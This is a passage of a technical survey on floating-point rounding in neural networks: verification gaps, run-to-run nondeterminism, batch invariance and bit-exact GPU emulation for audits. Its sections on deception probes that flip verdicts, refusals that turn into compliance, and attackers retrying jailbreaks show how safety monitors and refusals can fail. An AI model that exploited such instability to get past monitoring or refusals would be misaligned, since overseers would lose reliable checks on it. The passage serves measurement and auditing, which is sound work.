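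Errors other than rounding can also lead to a proof about the wrong network. Developers usually write a network in one program and export it to another format for the verifier. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists errors that can occur in steps like this, including a different rule for padding the edges of a picture, a wrong attention mask (which controls which tokens a language model can use at each position), and different preprocessing. These errors can change the output far more than rounding does, and the verifier will prove things about the exported version without giving any warning.

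### Putting floating-point operations into the proof

The most direct remedy is to prove the property for the program that runs. Manino and colleagues tried this by applying eight general-purpose software verifiers, which can reason about the rounding of each operation, to networks written in C.

One of their examples is SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to hidden values:

SoftSign(*x*) = *x* / (|*x*| + 1)

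In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, *x* / (1 + |*x*|), never decreases as *x* increases. In fp32, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.0000029 gives about 0.9374999. This happens because fp32 numbers just above 16 are about 0.0000019 apart, so adding 1 to the larger input rounds the denominator up enough to lower the quotient. A proof that relies on SoftSign never decreasing would therefore be wrong about the running code, and a software verifier can find the counterexample.

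These verifiers don't scale. Manino and colleagues assembled 912 test problems with known answers, ranging from single functions to whole networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems, an incorrect verdict on 3%, and no verdict on the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. The incorrect verdicts are particularly worrying because the verifiers were used to get a guarantee that holds for the running code.

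Specialized verifiers do better by working with bounds instead of exact program behaviour. ERAN, a set of tools built on an elaborated form of interval analysis, can account for rounding in networks larger than those in the C benchmark. But it adds a rounding allowance to each product, and the allowances build up from layer to layer. Murray tested ERAN's fast GPU version in its standard fp32 mode. For 90% of all the test digits, the network classified the picture correctly and the tool proved the property. In each of four other image tasks, both were true for at most 0.02% of the test pictures.

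### Adding an error term

Jia and Rinard reject the shortcut of proving slightly more than necessary, such as proving the property for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nobody has shown that the extra 0.00001 covers the rounding. Murray's method calculates how much allowance is needed.

The original certifier uses a Lipschitz constant *L*, a limit on how much one label's lead over another can change per unit of distance between inputs. If the lead at *x* is *m*, it cannot fall below *m* − *L*ε anywhere within distance ε. The certifier therefore approves *x* if *m* > *L*ε for every competing label, a check that takes milliseconds.

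The running network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make its output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray keeps the constant for the theoretical model and adds two error terms:

*m̂* − *L*ε − (*E*₁ + *E*₂) > 0

Here *m̂* is the running network's lead at *x*, *E*₁ bounds the rounding error in that lead, and *E*₂ bounds the rounding error in the lead at every other input within ε of *x*. Subtracting *E*₁ from *m̂* gives a lower bound on the exact lead at *x*. Subtracting *L*ε then gives a lower bound on the exact lead at any input within ε of *x*, and subtracting *E*₂ gives a lower bound on the running network's lead there. If the result is positive, the label cannot change. This resembles the earlier rule that a margin must exceed 2*e*, with *L*ε added to cover changes in the input.

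Suppose the measured lead is 0.65, *L* is 2 and ε is 0.3. The original check passes by 0.05. The new check also passes if *E*₁ + *E*₂ is 0.01, but if the sum is 0.06, the certifier can't certify the label, even though the label may well be stable.

The error terms come from a standard bound on the rounding error in a sum. As *TAO* (2025) derives it, if a computer adds *n* numbers one after another, then

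|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γ × (|*x*₁| + … + |*x*ₙ|), with γ = (*n* − 1)*u* / (1 − (*n* − 1)*u*)

where *u* is the largest relative error of one operation, 2⁻²⁴ in fp32. For the sum of 2²⁴, −2²⁴ and 1, γ is about 2 × 2⁻²⁴ and the absolute values add up to about 2²⁵, so the error is at most about 4. The exact sum is 1, so the computed one must lie between about −3 and 5. That is wider than the interval [0, 2] from following the deployed order, but a bound of this kind holds for any order, as Murray notes, so the certifier doesn't need to know the order.

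Murray computes the bound layer by layer. The error after a layer is at most the error before it times the most the layer can stretch a vector, plus the rounding error the layer adds. A separate check confirms that no number overflows.

The table gives the share of test inputs that the certifier approves in fp32. The last column uses a tighter version, in which the developer also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measures the difference.

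| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | With error terms | With error terms and measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters, 62 classes) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters, 47 classes) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

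The drop for CIFAR-10 comes mostly from the inputs, not the size of the network. The ByClass network has the same architecture and loses only about one percentage point. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the network, and the CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times as large as ε, compared with 35 times for ByClass. The allowance for rounding is therefore large relative to the input change that the proof is meant to cover.

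The certifier also rejected every false proof from Murray's earlier searches and certified nothing at the usual distances for the altered networks. But at fp16 it certified nothing for any network, because the error bound becomes useless when the number of terms times *u* reaches 1. With *u* = 2⁻¹¹, that happens at 2,048 terms, fewer than the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Many chips multiply in fp16 but add in fp32, which would reduce the error. Murray leaves that case for future work.

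These networks range from 216,000 parameters to about 4 million. The largest, for the physics task, has five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. Certifiers of the same general type that assume exact arithmetic have handled networks with billions of parameters. Many language models are also that large, but applying Murray's method to them would take more than scaling it up. The proof does not yet cover residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, or activation functions whose computation involves rounding, and language models typically use both. It also does not cover the special arithmetic of graphics cards. The theory is machine-checked, but the Python program that applies it is not.

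### Fixing the order or removing the rounding

If a developer can guarantee the order of operations, the verifier can use the same order, as in the 2²⁴ example, and get a tighter bound than one that allows for every order. Jia and Rinard recommend specifying what a verifier requires of the implementation, since switching to the Winograd algorithm or to bf16 could invalidate a proof. The developer then gives up those faster options and also needs to know the order of operations inside the chip, which manufacturers may not fully disclose.

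TorchLean removes the export step. George and colleagues built it inside Lean, a language for writing both programs and machine-checked proofs. The developer defines the network once and can either run that definition in fp32, with explicit rounding rules, or use it in a proof in exact arithmetic. Programs that run on Nvidia graphics cards remain outside the verified part, so a user who wants their speed has to trust them.

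Networks with very few inputs can be verified without a mathematical model of their arithmetic. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes rounding each input to one of a limited number of values, then running the deployed implementation on every combination. Two inputs with 256 values each require only 65,536 runs. The result is exact for that implementation, provided it always gives the same output for the same input. The network can be large as long as it runs quickly, but it can't have many inputs. A 784-pixel picture of a digit, with 256 values per pixel, would require 256⁷⁸⁴ runs, which is not feasible.

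The last remedy is to use integers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is always 1. Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a fixed step such as 1/256, has the same advantage. Products still need rounding to fit the available bits, but the designer can specify where the rounding happens.

Fixed-point operations are also simpler to describe in a proof. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) explains that each bit of a fixed-point result depends only on the matching bits of the two numbers and a carry from the previous position. Floating-point numbers must be aligned first because their exponents may differ.

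Jia and Rinard describe a way to get the same benefit on floating-point hardware. Suppose every activation is a multiple of 0.25 and every weight a multiple of 0.5. Then every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 0.125. If the rounding error is guaranteed to be below 0.0625, half that spacing, rounding each computed sum to the nearest multiple of 0.125 recovers the exact value. For example, a computed 0.371 becomes 0.375. Different implementations then agree exactly, whatever order they add the products in.

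The drawback of fixed-point arithmetic is that it changes the network itself. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) treats the exact, fp32 and fixed-point versions of a network as three different functions, and a proof about one is not a proof about the others. The developer has to verify the fixed-point version, deploy that version everywhere, and accept any loss of accuracy. Complete verification without a rounding gap exists for binarized networks, the extreme case in which weights and activations have only two possible values, but mainly for small image classifiers. In 2020, Jia and Rinard wrote that researchers had paid relatively little attention to training robust quantized networks and verifying them.

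## How much does one model vary between runs?

With random sampling switched off, a model's text still varies a lot from run to run, even on the same server. Its average scores vary much less. Most of the variation comes from the other requests the server is handling. They change the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When two tokens are nearly tied for the highest logit, the change in rounding may change which one the model picks.

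### Why other people's requests matter

When a model generates text, its kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation) normally add numbers in a fixed order, so a server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would return the same answers. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics card also gives the same bits every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, argues that the usual explanation for variation between runs is mostly wrong. That explanation is that a graphics card's many processing units work in parallel, and adding their results in whatever order they finish changes the rounding.

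The order does depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. When there are many requests, a kernel can give each processing unit whole sums. When there are only a few, this would leave most units idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several units and combines their partial results. Splitting a sum regroups its terms, which changes the rounding, as in the earlier bf16 example where 256 + 1 + 1 came to either 256 or 258. The differences in real kernels are usually much smaller, but even a small one can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

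A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives a request the same result whatever the batch size. Most kernels are not, and batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see, so the output looks random to them. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, using greedy decoding. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens and first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", which is also true. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

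Some changes in batch size don't affect the results, because kernels switch methods only at certain sizes. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found groups of batch sizes that gave identical results, although these groups became rarer as the text grew longer. Some kernels can give different results even when nothing changes. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a second run of the same bf16 computation on an Nvidia GH200 matched the first bit for bit at only 30% of positions. The cause was one Nvidia routine for attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. With that routine switched off, reruns were identical. Testers should therefore check that identical runs give identical results on their set-up before they attribute a difference to anything else.

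### What batch invariance costs

The simplest solution is to use one method at every batch size, but this gives up the methods that are fastest for small batches. Attention needs more care because its sums grow with the text, and splitting them saves a lot of time. The number of pieces usually depends on how many processing units are free, but Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of each piece instead. A sum over 1,000 earlier tokens is then always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

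Batch-invariant generation was slow at first. With its standard settings, vLLM, a popular serving program, took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42, which is 62% longer than standard. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, another serving program, using its two faster attention kernels. LMSYS still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

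The overhead has fallen a lot since then. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving. For attention it uses two kernels, one that computes a text's whole sum on one processing unit and one that spreads the sum over several when units would otherwise be idle. Both add the numbers in the same order, so the server can switch between them without changing the result. The report describes the overhead of this method as negligible but gives no figure.

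Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because serving software chooses between kernels based on the batch. Their system fixes those few choices in advance, tuned to the traffic the operator expects. On two models, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang. The tuning can slow generation if the traffic changes. In the worst case, settings tuned for chat took more than four times as long on long documents as settings tuned for those documents. The guarantee of repeatable results also covers only one deployment, so a different chip may still give different numerical results.

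Another approach is to make only the requests that need it deterministic. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes LLM-42, which generates text the fast way, rechecks the chosen requests with a fixed order of additions, and regenerates any tokens that don't match. This approach may no longer save much time. Xin and colleagues adapted LLM-42 to their own software and found it 15 to 20% slower than Detent in live serving, even when LLM-42 made only 2% of requests deterministic and Detent made all of them deterministic.

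Developers want batch invariance largely for training. In reinforcement learning, serving software generates a model's answers, and a separate training program works out how likely each token was and adjusts the weights. If the two programs round differently, the adjustments are slightly wrong, and the errors can build up and make the model worse, even if the same rounding differences would only reword an answer in normal use. Xin and colleagues trained a small model with a recipe known to be unstable in bf16. With standard software, its average reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 within about 200 steps. When the two programs agreed bit for bit, the reward rose to 0.84.

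### How quickly the texts diverge

The most worrying figures come from reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics card, two numbers of cards and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, more than 90% of answers to 500 maths problems differed somewhere between set-ups in bf16, compared with 2.2% in fp32.

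On the competition problems of AIME 2024, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups in bf16, and the length of a typical answer had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. In fp32 both standard deviations were zero. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On the 500 maths problems, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 1 point. The wording of long answers is unstable on both tests, but the score is seriously unstable only when the test is small.

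Yuan and colleagues also give an example of a near-tie. Where two runs' answers diverged, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the logits were 0.125 apart in the first run and practically equal in the second. A gap of 0.125 is a single bf16 step for numbers between 16 and 32, so if the logits were in that range, rounding one of them to the next bf16 number would be enough to close the gap.

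Running everything in fp32 almost removes the variation but takes twice the memory and time of bf16. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores weights in bf16 and converts each to fp32 just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full fp32, and with it fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

Khatri measured how quickly runs diverge in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, using batches of 4, 8 and 16 requests in fp32, fp16 and bf16. The models continued film reviews, text messages and quiz questions for 20 tokens with greedy decoding. The first three rows of the table compare pairs of runs that differ only in batch size. The last row compares pairs that differ in number format, and most of these also differ in batch size, graphics card or both.

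| What changed | First token differs | Tokens differ at position 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in fp32 | 0% | 0% |
| Batch size, in fp16 | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Batch size, in bf16 | 2.1% | 25% |
| Format, from fp32 to bf16 | 2.6% | 32% |

If every token had an independent 2.1% chance of flipping, and texts never came back together, the share that had diverged by token 20 would be

1 − (1 − 0.021)²⁰ ≈ 0.35

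The measured 25% is lower and corresponds to about 1.4% per token. Texts that diverge and then match again explain little of the gap, since only 26% differed at any of the four positions Khatri recorded. Near-ties may be more common at the first token, where the model must continue an already complete message. Or some prompts may produce many near-ties and others almost none, in which case the flips would fall repeatedly on the same texts and fewer texts would diverge overall. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

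Either way, the rate of 1.4% per token does not hold in every case. At that rate, fewer than a quarter of the Feynman texts would have reached token 103 unchanged, but all of them did. Xin and colleagues found that changing only the server's load altered the text of 790 out of 1,319 answers to short school maths problems for one model and 484 for another.

### Probes are steadier than the text they read

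Some developers monitor their models with activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception or misuse. Probes add little compute because the model computes the activations anyway. A developer usually trains a probe under one batch size and number format, then runs it under others in deployment.

To see whether this matters, Khatri trained 768 probes on two easy tasks, telling positive film reviews from negative ones and telling spam from ordinary messages. Khatri trained each probe on activations at batch size 4 in one format, then tested it on the other formats.

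Probes that read the last token of the prompt were very stable. Their accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed between runs. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts changed, almost all of them in cases where the two runs had written different text. Where the texts matched, 0.15% of verdicts changed, compared with 12.9% where they had diverged. The 12.9% rate was about the same whether the batch size or the format had caused the divergence. In fp32, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

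At the end of the prompt, the same change of batch size in bf16 altered 0.14% of probe verdicts and 2.1% of the models' next tokens. Next tokens changed more often because the top two of more than 100,000 candidates often have close scores, while a probe has only two classes and its score is usually far from the boundary between them.

Results would probably be worse for safety monitoring. Detecting deception is harder than detecting spam, and operators set safety probes to raise few false alarms, so more cases may lie near the threshold. Busy servers also use batches much larger than 16. Khatri suggests running the finished text through the model again under fixed settings before applying the probe. That makes the verdict on a given text repeatable, but the text can still vary between runs.

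### Refusals that flip

Some differences between runs are harmless, such as "Queens, New York" becoming "New York City", but a change from refusal to compliance may not be. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batch size alone can turn a refusal into compliance. With greedy decoding on three small models, the automatic score changed for 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary knowledge questions. Kadadekar read 63 of the flagged cases and found only 17 real changes in behaviour, which lowers the rate for safety prompts to about 0.16%. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change.

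Across 15 models the rate ranged from 0 to 2.39%, and safety answers were no more likely to change than other answers. The type of safety training made no detectable difference. The best predictor was how often a model's text changed at all. The direction of the changes was not consistent. In the larger group, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance, while in the three small models slightly more of the changes were towards the unsafe answer.

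Kadadekar also reran 55 cases in which the score had changed. The score changed again in 22 of them with standard kernels and in none with batch-invariant kernels, which is good evidence that batching caused the changes.

Random sampling has a much larger effect. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models 876 harmful requests at four temperatures. The temperature divides the logits before the software turns them into probabilities, so a higher value gives unlikely tokens a better chance. A temperature of zero means greedy decoding. Larsen ran each temperature with five seeds, the starting numbers for the random draws, and had another language model label each answer as refusing, partly complying or complying. The table shows the share of requests whose label varied across the five seeds.

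| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 5.1% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 17.2% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 23.6% |

In Larsen's study, 5 to 12% of the labels changed between seeds at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference. This is far more than in Kadadekar's study. Part of the gap comes from Larsen's method, which counts a request if any one of five answers differs, even if the change is only from refusing to partly complying. The labelling model is also inconsistent, and Larsen attributes at least 9 of the 81 flips for Qwen 2.5 to that alone. The true share could be much higher, since about three quarters of the cases Kadadekar checked by hand were scoring errors. Kadadekar's lower figure therefore seems more believable for greedy decoding,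 although it relies on a single reviewer and three small models.

The flips are concentrated in requests where the right answer is unclear. For Llama, 89% of requests involving copyright were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable.

### What one transcript is worth

Flips like these barely change a measured rate. Across three levels of server load, Xin and colleagues saw one model change its final answer on 33 of 1,319 maths problems, while its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Khatri found the same pattern in the probes. At the twentieth token, 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other, so the change in accuracy was only about a ninth of the share of verdicts that changed.

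The cancellation doesn't help anyone who has only one answer. If a model complies with a certain harmful request 10% of the time, a single test will show a refusal nine times out of ten. Suppose a tester runs the request *n* times independently and the model refuses every time. At 95% confidence, the chance of compliance could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Refusals in a row | Compliance could still be as high as |
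|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One safe answer is therefore very weak evidence of how a model handles that request, and a refusal rate over many requests is better evidence about the model. Larsen recommends one sample at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and ten for results that combine several temperatures. That is enough to learn what a model usually does, but ruling out a rare failure takes hundreds of samples.

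The runs also have to be independent, but repeated greedy runs are not. All 1,000 Feynman texts had the same first 102 tokens, so they provide only one observation of that opening. If the prompt had been a harmful request and the model had refused in its first sentence, the other 999 runs would have added almost no information about whether it refuses.

A harmful answer is different. One genuine transcript proves that the system can produce it, even if nobody manages to get it again.

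### Should developers remove the variation?

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that bitwise determinism, where every run gives identical output, should not be the main goal. They would put two weaker aims first, a stable distribution of outputs and a stable meaning when the wording changes. They also argue that testing one fixed answer per prompt misses rare harmful answers, and that once an attacker finds a jailbreak that works, determinism makes it work every time.

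The first point is correct, as the table of refusals shows, but it applies only to testing with greedy decoding alone. Batch-invariant kernels also work with random sampling. To draw a token, LMSYS's software adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and takes the highest total, which is mathematically the same as drawing from the model's probabilities. It calculates the random numbers from a seed, so the same prompt and seed always give the same token. A tester can run 1,000 seeds, count the failures and replay any of them exactly.

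Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from rounding noise at the start of their paper. But most of their argument is about the harm of giving up sampling, and removing the noise doesn't require that. The noise is also a poor substitute for sampling, since it varies an answer only where two tokens are nearly tied.

Their point about jailbreaks is partly right, but on a service that samples at random, an attacker can try again. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. Repeatable behaviour also lets the developer confirm a reported jailbreak and check that a fix works.

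Most safety claims don't require bit-identical runs. Measuring a refusal rate, for example, requires only a stable distribution of outputs, and a developer who can't use batch-invariant inference can measure the rate at the batch sizes the server will use, as Kadadekar recommends. Bit-identical runs matter more for replaying a particular failure or proving which model wrote a text.

Agents, which are models that use tools and act on the results, can vary between runs even if the model returns identical bits for the same input. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer support agent that answers the same complaint by checking the account in one run and recommending a human in another. One different token can change which tool the agent calls, and everything after that depends on what the tool returns. Databases and web pages also change between runs, and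 fixing the seed doesn't prevent this. To replay an agent's run, a tester has to record what every tool returned as well as the seed.

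## Can another machine reproduce the deployed arithmetic?

An ordinary processor (CPU) can reproduce the output of a graphics card (GPU) bit for bit, and one researcher has done this for a complete pass through a small language model. The CPU program must copy how the chip multiplies and adds, the order in which the software combines partial sums, and the chip's approximations of functions such as the exponential. The operator must also keep a record of the original run. If the record is incomplete, an auditor can still test statistically whether the numerical differences between the two runs are too large to be harmless.

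### How a Tensor Core adds

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, which Nvidia's chips do in their Tensor Cores. A Tensor Core multiplies several pairs of numbers and adds all the products to a running total in one step. Researchers have worked out the exact rules for this step by giving the chips carefully chosen numbers.

*Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) describes how the tensor cores in eleven Nvidia GPUs multiply and add numbers. The unit computes each product exactly, then shifts the products and the running total to align their binary digits with those of the largest value. It keeps a fixed number of digits and drops any lower ones without rounding. It then adds the resulting values as integers and truncates the total to fp32.

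In the small example from Badash and colleagues, two chips gave 0 and 0.0020 because one keeps one more binary digit than the other. The four products are 65504, 0.001, −65504 and 0.001. The leading binary digit of 65504 stands for 2¹⁵. An L40S keeps 24 digits after it, down to 2⁻⁹, or about 0.00195. Each 0.001 is smaller than that and is dropped, the two large products cancel, and the answer is 0. An H100 keeps 25 digits after the leading one, down to about 0.00098. It therefore keeps each 0.001 as 0.00098, and the total is 0.00195, or 0.0020 to four decimal places.

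Badash and colleagues attribute the 0.0020 to an A100, but this is probably a mistake. Their own tests found the same structure in the A100 and the L40S, and Khattak and Mikaitis found that the two behave identically in fp16, so both should return 0.

AMD's chips use different rules. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) found that the MI100 computes the exact sum of four fp16 products and the running total, then rounds once. The table applies these published models to the same four products.

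| Chip | fp16 products added in one step | Smallest digit kept beside 65504 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 4 | 0.0039 | 0 |
| Nvidia A100, L40S | 8 | 0.00195 | 0 |
| Nvidia H100, B200 | 16 | 0.00098 | 0.00195 |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | no limit | 0.00200 |

A programmer would be unlikely to guess some of the rules. On a V100, adding 2⁻²³ twice to the product 1.5 × 1.5 gives 2.25 + 2⁻²², but adding it twice to 1 × 2.25 gives 2.25. The chip aligns each product using the exponents of its two factors. Both factors of 1.5 × 1.5 have exponent 0, while 2.25 has exponent 1, which moves the cut-off one bit to the left and removes the small terms. An emulator that aligned terms using only the products' values would get one of these cases wrong.

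The same chip can also use more than one set of arithmetic rules. For 8-bit floating-point inputs, the H100's native instruction keeps 13 binary digits after the leading position, while another instruction converts the inputs to fp16 first and keeps 25. According to Khattak and colleagues, no software setting makes the matrix units of different generations agree, so matching bits requires using the same kind of chip or imitating its arithmetic.

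### Working out the rules by experiment

Badash and colleagues' system, Hawkeye, recovers these rules with a series of tests. To find the order of addition, it chooses a group from sixteen products and the running total, and sets that group to large values that cancel out, such as 2²⁰ and −2²⁰. It sets the rest to the tiny value 2⁻²⁰. It then repeats the calculation with zeros in place of the large values. If the chip adds the chosen group separately, the large values cancel before the tiny ones are added, and the two results match. Otherwise, some of the tiny values are lost to limited precision when they are added to the large ones, and the results differ.

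The A100 adds the running total and the first eight products as one group, then adds the other eight products. The H100 adds all seventeen numbers at once.

To find the internal precision, Hawkeye computes 1 − 1 + 2⁻ᶜ with increasing *c* until the result is zero. The largest *c* that gives a nonzero result is 24 on the A100, and the H100 has one more bit of precision. To find the rounding rule, Hawkeye replaces the last term with 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴. Rounding to nearest, with ties to even, would give 2⁻²³. The A100 returns 2⁻²⁴, so it must be truncating.

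Badash and colleagues report a 100% success rate in reproducing multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Their detailed results cover 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices, all of which matched bit for bit. One 4,096 × 4,096 multiplication took between 41 and 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro, depending on the number format and the GPU being imitated. They did not combine these multiplications into a whole model.

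Targeted tests find only the features that somebody thought to look for. When Khattak and Mikaitis built models from such tests alone, the models' outputs differed from the V100's on 22.5% of random fp16 inputs and from the A100's on 15.5%. A model they rebuilt from an earlier study differed from the V100 on 55.4%. So they compared each model with the real chip on random inputs, studied the mismatches and corrected the model, until no mismatches remained in tests of 10 million to 100 million inputs.

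A match on random inputs does not prove that the arithmetic is the same. Two lists of sixteen 8-bit numbers can take about 10⁷⁷ different values, so a test can cover only a tiny fraction of them. One rule for extremely small bf16 numbers was found only after a user reported a mismatch. It changed 0.006% of A100 results in a test that used such numbers, and a test with ordinary numbers might never have revealed it.

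Independent work makes further surprises less likely. Hawkeye's tests found the same rule and cut-off for extremely small numbers. *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) modelled eight generations of Nvidia chips and two of AMD's, and matched the hardware on more than a million random sets of matrices for each instruction. The published models are probably correct for the numbers a language model normally produces.

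### The order of addition in software

A Tensor Core adds at most a few dozen products in one step, so software has to split up a language model's much longer sums. The models by Khattak and Mikaitis omit this splitting and apply one Tensor Core repeatedly from the start of the sum to the end.

On Nvidia chips the software is often cuBLAS, a closed-source library that chooses a method based on the sizes of the matrices. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) worked out its order of addition from its outputs. They filled a row with zeros except for one tiny number at the start and an adjacent pair, 1024 and −1024, further along. If the pair belongs to the same partial sum as the tiny number, the tiny number is lost to rounding when 1024 is added, and the result is zero. If the pair belongs to a later partial sum, it cancels there and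 the result is the tiny number.

In a sum of 576 terms, the result was zero when the pair began anywhere from position 1 to 191, but the tiny number reappeared when the pair began at position 192. Moving the pair further showed another boundary at 384, so cuBLAS had split the sum into three parts of 192 terms.

The software can divide the output matrix among processing units in any way without changing the result, because each output number still has its own sum. But splitting a sum into parts does affect the result, as does the number format in which the software stores the parts before combining them.

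Yang and colleagues used these findings to write their own version of cuBLAS's matrix multiplication. On a GB300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, they compared the two on 110,813 random combinations of matrix sizes in fp16. The results were identical in all but 60, which differed because of a bug in cuBLAS. In a sum of 8,648 terms, for example, cuBLAS assigned 960 terms to each of nine groups of threads, which makes 8,640, and never added the last eight. PyTorch, the most common software for running these models, does not normally use the faulty method. If a deployed system did use it, an emulator would have to leave out the same terms to match.

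Their version runs on the GPU itself, so it reproduces the library's choices but relies on the chip's own arithmetic. On large multiplications it ran at 56 to 93% of the speed of cuBLAS. An automatically generated version that could add in any order ran at 61 to 88%, so fixing the order accounts for little of the slowdown, most of which comes from replacing a highly tuned library.

They also wrote a tool that checks whether two compiled programs will always give identical bits. Across 51,152 compiled versions of 47 programs, every pair it marked as identical matched in tests, but it often fails to identify programs that do match. A developer could use a tool like this to check whether earlier numerical results remain valid after a change to a matrix-multiplication program, but only if the later step that turns the compiled program into machine code stays the same.

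### Emulating a whole model

For *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Naci Cankaya wrote a program that runs the language model Qwen3-4B on a CPU and predicts the numbers a GPU would produce at each stage.

Besides the sums, the emulator has to copy how the chip computes functions. A model uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities, and reciprocals and square roots to keep activations at a steady size. Nvidia chips approximate these with special circuits, whose results can be up to two units off in the last binary place. Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through the relevant instructions and saved the results in tables. The table for the base-2 exponential is 4 gigabytes. Sines and cosines, which the model uses to keep track of token positions, come from a software library that differs slightly between GPUs and CPUs. The GPU's compiler also merges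 some multiplications with the additions that follow, so the result is rounded once instead of twice, and the emulator has to do the same.

Each layer of the model has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The emulator matched every number in the feed-forward block on four GPUs, the A100, L40, L40S and H100, when they used Nvidia's open-source library. The published comparison for the attention block used an A100, and all 71 million numbers matched. Cankaya also checked a full forward pass, from the input tokens through all 36 layers to the logits, and found no differences, but did this only on the A100.

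The one known mismatch with cuBLAS on the H100 occurred for a text of 100 tokens, where the library used a proprietary method that Cankaya had not decoded. In one matrix multiplication, 37.9% of the numbers differed. The mismatch disappeared at 250 tokens because the library had switched to another method.

To reproduce a run's arithmetic, an auditor needs a record of the following:

- the model of GPU
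- the exact weights, in the number format the server used
- how the operator divided the model among GPUs
- the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each forward pass

The record needs the batch size for each pass, which is one whole number, but not the contents of the other requests, which make no difference. If the server reads prompts and writes answers in the same pass, the record also needs the length and type of each request. An operator with batch-invariant kernels can omit the batch size. Reproducing randomly sampled text also requires the sampling settings and the seed.

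GPUs of the same type gave identical results, even when rented from different hosting companies. Software versions mattered more. On an A100, upgrading CUDA, Nvidia's programming toolkit, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's activations by 1 to 5%, while upgrading from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing.

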